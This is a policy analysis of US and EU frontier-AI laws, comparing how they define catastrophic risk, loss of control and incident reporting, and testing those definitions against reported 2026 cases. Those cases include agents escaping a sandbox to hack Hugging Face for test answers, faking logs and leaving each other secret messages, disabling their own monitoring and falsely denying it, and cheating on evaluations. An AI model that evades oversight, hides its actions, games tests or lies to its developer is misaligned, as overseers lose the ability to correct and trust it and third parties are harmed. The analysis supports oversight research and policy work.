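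In December 2006, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act clarified that BioShield's biological agents could include organisms that cause infectious disease. It also let the health department pay companies as they reached milestones, instead of waiting for a finished product. The clarification made it easier to argue that a natural pathogen belonged in the program, but the act kept the requirement for a finding, which was still in the law in 2014.

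A finding did not guarantee a treatment or vaccine either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* noted that ten years after BioShield began, the government still lacked them for many of the agents it considered most threatening.

### Research left off the lists

Exclusion from BioShield probably harmed work on a disease more than exclusion from NIAID's priority list did. Scientists who studied microbes not on the list could still apply for NIAID's ordinary grants, whose budget grew until at least 2005. But without a material threat finding, a company whose drug had no commercial market might have had no buyer.

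NIAID's list was also wide enough to help with many natural diseases. Funding for *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, rose by 560 percent between 2000 and 2004, and much of the increase came from the biodefense budget. If the list had been limited to the classic bioweapons, *Shigella* researchers would have had to compete for ordinary grants. In *Casting a Wider Net for Countermeasure R&D Funding Decisions*, Klotz (2008) objected to prioritizing bioweapon attacks over natural disease and a possible flu pandemic when funding countermeasures, and called for more public debate about the risk assessments behind those decisions.

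Listing a pathogen as a threat can help or hurt research on it, depending on whether the government attaches funding or restrictions to the list. Tuberculosis funding at NIAID doubled between 2000 and 2004, partly because the drug-resistant form counted as a biodefense priority. In 2025, the government attached a funding ban to its definition of dangerous research, and NIH suspended tuberculosis grants.

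## Which routes to catastrophe AI laws name

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The laws mainly require the largest developers to assess certain dangers and publish how they manage them, and each law's definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which dangers those are. None of the three laws forbids a line of research or brings biodefense-style funding, so their definitions have lighter consequences than the gain-of-function ban's did.

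All three definitions include loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes it, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI did too. Most of the texts that leave it out are proposals that never became law. The state laws have a different gap, in their coverage of cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help.

### The routes in each text

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to many deaths or very large property losses in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

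The current definition of catastrophic risk in New York's RAISE Act comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). That definition and the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word.

The EU code, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the act is binding. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Companies that sign must assess all four and also look for other risks on a similar scale.

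The table compares these texts with two earlier measures, Biden's order and California's vetoed SB 1047, and with three proposals: a framework that four US senators published in 2024, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (a rival to the bill that Illinois passed), and the *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

| Text | Weapons assistance | Cyberattack | Unsupervised crime | Evasion of control | Manipulation |
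|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes, as loss of control | Yes |
| 2023 US executive order (revoked) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by deception or obfuscation | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes, on critical infrastructure | Yes, many crimes | Not separately | No |
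| 2024 Senate framework (proposal) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rival Illinois bill | Yes | Only as an unsupervised crime | Yes, most crimes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Yes | Yes | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | Yes | No |

Only the EU code covers manipulation. The state laws come closest with "theft by false pretense", which would cover an unsupervised AI agent that defrauded people of enough money but not one that swayed an election with lies.

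Whatever the route, the state definitions also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so an agent that evaded control during a lawful military operation might not count. They also exclude risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which mainly narrows the weapons route.

### Cyberattacks that people direct

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that all the US bills it examined cover cyberattacks. The state laws do so only in a limited sense.

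Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find flaws in a hospital chain's software. Gang members approve every step, and the attack causes $2 billion in damage. The attack seems to fall outside all three routes, because the model did not help with any of the four listed kinds of weapon, acted under human oversight, and never evaded its user's control. If the gang had given the model a target and left it running unsupervised overnight, the second route would probably have applied.

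This is a little odd, because California's legislature listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers that led it to act. The drafters may have overlooked the case, or they may have thought ordinary computer crime laws covered human hackers. Those laws can punish the gang, but they don't require the developer to assess beforehand how much its model could help such a gang.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act mostly fills this gap. It adds cyber weapons to the weapons route, so a model would count if it gave a hacker help that is not publicly available, even if the hacker supervised it throughout. SB 1047 had also covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

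### Naming loss of control, or reaching it through another harm

A definition can cover some losses of control without mentioning them. For example, a power company might let an AI agent run part of the electricity grid. The agent follows a bad plan and ignores its operators' orders to stop, causing a blackout that kills 120 people. Nobody intended harm, and the agent had permission to use the controls, so this isn't clearly a cyberattack.

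A definition limited to misuse would not cover the blackout. The rival Illinois bill might, because it includes unsupervised conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a human did it. A human operator who ignored orders to stop and killed 120 people would probably have committed such a crime. But lawyers would have to draw an analogy between the software and a human's state of mind, which is difficult. The bill would not apply if a human could have lawfully done what the agent did, however hard the operators had tried to stop the agent.

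The state laws list fewer crimes, and a reckless blackout might not count as murder, assault, extortion or theft. But the blackout doesn't have to resemble a listed crime, because the agent evaded its user's control, which is a separate route under these laws. Because of the words "or user", the blackout would count even if the developer could still have switched the agent off.

The state laws still require a developer to consider whether its model could escape control only to the extent that this could contribute to mass casualties or huge losses. The EU code treats loss of control as a danger in itself. Companies that sign it must assess whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if nobody has worked out which disaster would follow.

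The difference matters most for early research. Scientists may be able to show in a test that a model hides its actions from its overseers long before they can say how this would kill anyone. That finding is directly relevant under the EU code, but a developer under the state laws could acknowledge it and still conclude that it posed no foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe.

California's law does not define "evading". Nor does it define "loss of control", which it uses separately for incidents that developers must report. Suppose an ordinary software fault disables an agent's stop button, and the agent carries on with its task. People have lost control of the agent, but it is debatable whether it has evaded anything. A court might read "evading" to mean only that the model got out of human control, or it might require some active step by the model.

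Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. Some researchers' definitions require an AI system more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable one. The EU code's definition does not imply that a loss of control is permanent. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science, uses the term only when people have no clear path to regaining control. The blackout agent would probably meet the EU's definition, but it would not meet the report's if engineers could disconnect it the next day.

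The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming," pursues goals that its operators did not intend, or subverts shutdown mechanisms. Read literally, it would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words after a user asks for 500. The definition mentions harm to humanity, but apparently only in its last item, on unpredictable behavior.

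Stix and colleagues propose dividing these cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. They call the mildest cases "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The chatbot would at most be a deviation. The state laws avoid this problem by requiring large-scale harm, so defining "evading" narrowly matters less there than it would in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

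### How evasion of control got into American law

The October 2023 executive order was the first major US measure to name ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as by making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

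The order's example of loss of control involved deception, so it did not cover an agent that openly ignored a command to stop. But the order introduced its examples with "such as", so an official could still have argued that such an agent posed a serious risk. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

President Trump revoked the entire order, including the parts on weapons and cyberattacks, on his first day in office in January 2025. The revocation is therefore weak evidence of what his administration thought about loss of control.

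California's SB 1047 covered autonomous AI less directly. Its final version listed mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, and other grave harms of comparable severity. It did not list escape from human control as a separate route, so a model that escaped would have been covered only if it also caused one of these harms.

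SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not include the words "loss of control", but the bill's duties dealt with control more concretely than any state law does now. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objections were that it covered models based on their cost and size, even though he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not single out its treatment of autonomous AI.

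Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report strongly emphasized transparency and, as Stix and colleagues note, mentioned loss of control. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, amended SB 53 to use the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

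The law imposed weaker duties but was more explicit about loss of control. The legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. The operative definition treats evasion of control as a separate route to catastrophe.

New York followed a similar path. The legislature's original RAISE Act covered "critical harm", which a model could cause through weapons or autonomous criminal conduct, and barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without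 adequate specificity".

The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new definition kept the same general categories but added evasion of developer or user control. The legislature also dropped the ban on deployment. New York's law therefore names loss of control largely because the state copied California, and Hochul's stated reasons give no sign that she wanted to change which dangers it covered. The legislature left California's mention of malfunctions and loss of control out of its own findings, but this makes no practical difference because findings impose no duties.

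Illinois also copied the definition, although its legislature could have chosen the rival bill, which did not list evasion as a route to catastrophe. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026.

California decided that loss of control belongs in a catastrophic-risk law, and the other two states adopted its text, so the three laws don't represent three independent decisions. The shared text helps companies, which can prepare one set of documents for all three states, but it also carries any flaw in California's wording, such as the gap for human-directed cyberattacks, into the other two laws.

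In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. If the moratorium had passed, SB 53 might never have taken effect, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to copy it.

The final laws in both California and New York name evasion in their definitions and impose lighter duties than legislators first proposed. The lighter duties may have made some people more willing to accept the inclusion of evasion, but Newsom and Hochul gave other reasons for wanting changes.

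### What developers must do about a covered danger

The main duties in California's law apply to large frontier developers, which the law identifies by the computing power they use and their revenue. Each developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it uses outside experts to check its work. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally, and report certain incidents.

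One item in the framework specifically covers loss of control. The company must describe how it manages risks from its own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This could matter a lot, because a company may use its strongest models for months before releasing them, and an AI agent working inside the company may have access to the company's code and computers.

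The law leaves companies to decide which tests to run and what result would be too dangerous. A company could set its threshold for evasion so high that no current model would reach it, but it would have to publish that threshold, and outsiders could criticize it. It could not lawfully publish a strict threshold and ignore it, because the law requires companies to comply with their own frameworks and bars materially false statements about their compliance. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

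New York's duties are nearly the same, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce them. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each item, which might discourage vague frameworks. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company has complied with the law, but does not have to test any models. A company that faithfully follows a poor method for detecting evasion could therefore pass. The framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

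The EU code goes further by requiring a company that signs to evaluate its models for each of the four risks, set levels of risk in advance, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not release the model. The company also sends a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. It still makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, but must do so for loss of control as well as for weapons.

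### Proposals that leave loss of control out

The framework for extreme AI risks that Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published in April 2024 is the clearest example of an official proposal that leaves out loss of control. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators warned that terrorists or hostile governments could exploit advanced models. Their proposal would have required developers to notify a federal oversight body when they trained the most powerful models, and to get a license before releasing them.

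Loss of control is not on that list, so an agent that evaded its developer would have counted only if it also created one of the four threats. The grid agent in the earlier example probably would not have. The wording does not strictly require a human attacker, since an agent could start a cyberattack by itself. But the senators' explanation was about misuse, so a regulator following it would have had little reason to test whether people could shut a model down.

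Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on a similar bill in 2026 with Senate Majority Leader John Thune. Cruz described it as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out loss of control and even cyberattacks. Klobuchar spoke more generally of guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems". The draft was not public, and its definitions may not match either senator's short description.

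The rival Illinois bill is a less clear case. It does not name evasion as a route to catastrophe, but it does cover a model that commits crimes without meaningful human intervention, so it is not limited to misuse. Unusually, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been protected from liability for critical harms, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Because the definition leaves out evasion, the developer would not have had to consider it in its protocol, but it also would not have gained this protection for harms outside the definition.

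### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but it had several proposals that dealt with loss of control in different ways.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its plan to override state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

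Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It used many of the same terms as the June draft, including "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the government would license to assess the very largest developers. These bodies would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. They would have to consider evasion of control as one of the routes to catastrophe.

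The July bill was stronger than California's law on this subject in one way and weaker in another. It made any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident required no harm. But unlike California's law, the bill did not specifically require a company's framework to cover models that circumvent oversight inside the company.

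Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised version with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

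The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its definition of danger would matter much more than the one in California's SB 53. A company that assesses loss of control under SB 53 can still release its model whatever it finds, but a licensing body could refuse permission. A vague definition would also do more harm under the MONITOR Act, because companies would not know which behavior might keep a model off the market.

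The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. This liability would cover many of the same cases as an evasion route, but a victim might only have to show that the model did something unintended, not that it had escaped anyone's control. The government could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months.

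The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying their most advanced systems. The department would estimate the likelihood of loss of control and of other incidents, such as hostile groups using AI as a weapon. The bill's very broad definition would do less harm in a research program, where officials could sort trivial cases from serious ones, than it would as grounds for a penalty.

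### The arguments for and against naming it

Supporters of naming loss of control in AI laws increasingly point to real incidents. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), wrote that developers had begun to "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". Baeza Garcia, in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), reported that members of the House proposed in July 2026 to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, after an OpenAI model autonomously carried out a hack.

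Opponents of SB 1047 had made nearly the opposite argument two years earlier. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms that AI was already causing, such as misinformation and discrimination. This was a reasonable point about priorities in 2024. It is now a much weaker reason to leave out loss of control, although a legislature could still decide to address other harms first.

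A better objection is that nobody knows how to measure the danger well. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on plans for a federal framework, warns that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist. It also warns that Congress could override state laws quickly, while the methods needed to replace them would take years to develop. Stix and colleagues add that without a clear definition, people may raise the alarm over minor events and make the public skeptical of serious ones.

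These are good reasons not to make release depend on a single test score for loss of control. They are weaker reasons to leave loss of control out of a law like California's, which lets companies choose their own methods and requires them to publish the results. Even without a standard metric, a company can describe how it looks for evasion and admit that its methods are poor. Leaving loss of control out would also remove one reason to develop better methods.

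The reasons legislators give don't always match what their bills cover. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support the June draft. But the FRONTIER Act, which she cosponsored the next month, also covered evasion of control, in almost the same words California had used.

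## How much harm must occur: thresholds applied to the AI incidents of 2026

Most AI laws require a minimum amount of harm, so a law that lists loss of control as a risk may still not apply when a company loses control of a model. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. None of these break-ins is known to have injured anyone, and California officials decided that the best-known one fell below the state's reporting threshold.

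### The numbers in the laws

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. New York and Illinois use the same figures. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries would meet the threshold without any deaths. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share price does not count, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

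The harm must also come from "a single incident", a term the law does not define. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies over a month. The losses total $2 billion, but its developer could argue that these were 1,000 incidents, each far below the threshold.

Nothing about AI makes 50 the natural cutoff. An earlier version of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people, according to another 2025 California Assembly analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number and set its damage threshold at $500 million. The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for the "serious incidents" that companies must report, so a single death can qualify.

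### What developers must report

The 50-person and $1 billion figures mainly determine which risks a developer has to plan for. A separate definition, of a "critical safety incident", determines what it has to report. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
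- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- people lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The last kind does not count if it happens during a test designed to elicit that behavior.

The loss-of-control clause makes an incident reportable if even one person is injured, but it doesn't count property damage. For example, an agent might escape its operators' control and destroy a hospital chain's records, causing $900 million in damage but no injuries. The loss-of-control clause would not apply, and neither would the catastrophic-risk clause, because its threshold for damage is $1 billion. The incident would be reportable only if the model had also deceived the developer.

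Only the deception clause can therefore cover a near miss, an incident that could have done great harm but didn't.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. On the state's reporting form, the developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has filed one.

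### The Hugging Face breach

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that agents built on at least two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the agents apparently broke in to get the test's answers.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the breach against the four clauses, which are identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The deception clause has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI could dispute all of them.

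It was unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for tests was less of an obstacle, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

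Arnold and Llerena considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition to meet, since the breach did limited financial damage and fell far short of the scale of disaster the law describes. There is a reasonable argument that the condition was met, because the clause concerns risk, not damage. Suppose a company had estimated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of its agents causing a billion-dollar cyberattack, then raised that to 1 in 1,000 because of an incident like this one. The risk would have increased tenfold even if the incident did almost no damage. But the law doesn't define how large an increase is "material", and the company makes the first estimate.

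On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, reported after an investigation that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, and that around 700 of them had joined the attack.

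Faking a log is fairly clearly a deceptive technique, and logs are a basic tool for monitoring. The case for a mandatory report was stronger in September than when Snow testified, although it was still open to dispute whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met. The office did not announce a change of view, and told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

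California later sued OpenAI under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about.

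### Three other incidents

California has not published a decision on any of the three incidents below, so the last column is an interpretation of the law, based on company disclosures and press reports.

| Incident | Injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Deception to subvert the developer's monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Mandatory report in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
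| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | None known | None known | Arguable | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring | None known | Possibly, by one agent | Arguable | Possibly, for one agent |
| Claude models in real systems | None known | Anthropic found none | Arguable | Probably not |

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

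An agent that enters a government system without permission is plausibly out of its developer's control, so the first half of the loss-of-control clause is probably met. The second half, which requires death or bodily injury, is not met, since nobody is known to have died or been hurt. Even a leak of millions of medical records would not by itself be a bodily injury. The deception clause would require that the agent deceived OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that it did.

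A lower threshold in California would not necessarily have helped Australia. OpenAI would have reported the breach to California's emergency office, and the law lets the state pass such reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. That list does not include foreign governments, even when the incident involved their computers.

On October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

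This is the closest of the three to a reportable incident. The agents weakened their developer's monitoring, and they seem to have been doing ordinary work, not taking a test designed to elicit deception. But the clause covers a model that uses deception *to* subvert monitoring. The agent that gave the false denial had already weakened the monitoring, so OpenAI could argue that the deception came too late to count. A regulator could answer that a denial helps subvert monitoring if it delays the repair. The other agent is not known to have deceived anyone, so its case probably doesn't meet the deception condition.

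Whether the false denial showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe depends on what the agent could have done while the monitoring was weak, and for how long. OpenAI disclosed the cases publicly, but whether it also reported them to the state is unknown.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

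If that finding is right, it settles the question under the deception clause. It also means the law treats a reckless model more leniently than a deceptive one. In one of the four incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which could have harmed people outside the test. Anthropic would have had to report this only if someone had been injured or the damage had exceeded $1 billion.

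The deception clause also applies only to frontier models, which SB 53 defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies must publish reports on new models but don't have to say how many operations they used in training, so outsiders may be unable to check whether a particular model is covered.

Anthropic notified the affected organizations anyway. Its cyber threats policy manager, Kyla Guru, told California legislators that the company had found the first three cases by reviewing 141,000 of its own test logs (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). It did the review because OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face breach, also a near miss. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might never have noticed the three cases.

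### The draft bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill's main provision would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping control.

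TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how the procedure would work. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found a risk of this kind would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report it to the department. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

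Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A spokesperson said the draft turned proposals the company had promoted since June into legal text. In them, Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, and not to block state AI rules unless it also passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

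These statements explain why Anthropic wanted a federal law, but not why it chose such a high bar for blocking a model. Its own experience that summer may be one reason. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) notes that export controls had halted access to two of Anthropic's models from June 12 until July 1. Under the draft, officials would first have to show a specific and very large danger, and a judge would have to approve the suspension.

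Critics mostly attacked the draft's thresholds. TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the draft lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. The News International pointed out that the draft would regulate the company that wrote it.

The joke about 49 deaths isn't a very strong objection to a casualty threshold, because evaluators would be predicting what a model might do, and they can't predict casualties that precisely. A model that could help someone kill 49 people could almost always help someone kill 60.

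The word "imminent" probably matters more than the numbers. California's definition requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the harm can be years away. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model would give expert help with a biological weapon, and estimates a 5 percent chance that someone will use it within two years to kill thousands of people. That risk is foreseeable and material, but it is hard to call imminent, since nobody has identified an attacker or a plan. The draft is confidential, so it is unclear whether it defines the word. If courts gave the word its ordinary meaning, the government could often act only after a model had escaped or was being used in an attack.

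None of the 2026 incidents would clearly have met the draft's test. The Hugging Face breach involved a cyberattack and a loss of control, but officials would have had to persuade a judge that the same models were about to do more than $1 billion in damage.

The draft would also override some state laws, including those on incident reporting. Press accounts do not describe in detail what the bill would require in their place, so it is unclear whether regulators would receive more or fewer reports.

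### Focus against early warning

A high threshold for blocking a model is defensible, because a mistaken order could cost a company a great deal and deprive the public of a useful product. It is harder to defend for a short confidential report. Yet California's reporting clauses use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion as Anthropic's draft, which would require a company to withdraw a product.

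The main argument for a high reporting threshold is that it keeps officials focused on serious incidents. AI models often misbehave in minor ways. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every such case, a state emergency office could receive thousands of reports and overlook the few that mattered. Companies might also look less hard for problems if every discovery created paperwork and legal risk.

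The first concern is much weaker for serious incidents such as break-ins. Anthropic found three in 141,000 test logs. OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, but a small team could read 80 short reports in a few weeks. The concern about discouraging companies from looking for incidents is more persuasive. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing it by keeping reports confidential, letting companies combine and anonymize them, allowing more time for incidents that are not emergencies, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that a company can't avoid reporting incidents by not checking for them.

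The argument for a low threshold is that near misses provide most of the evidence about loss of control. Suppose one break-in in 1,000 leads to a billion-dollar disaster. A state that received a report of every break-in could study hundreds of them before the first disaster and learn which safeguards fail. If it received reports only of disasters, it would most likely get none for the first several hundred break-ins, and its first report would describe an event already in the news.

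This is a particular problem for SB 53, because one of its main purposes is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate information about AI risks for future policy, and argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. KQED raised the related problem that nobody in government can tell how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to mention it.

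In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could" get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Some of the motive may be commercial, since an expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that smaller competitors would struggle to afford the safeguards.

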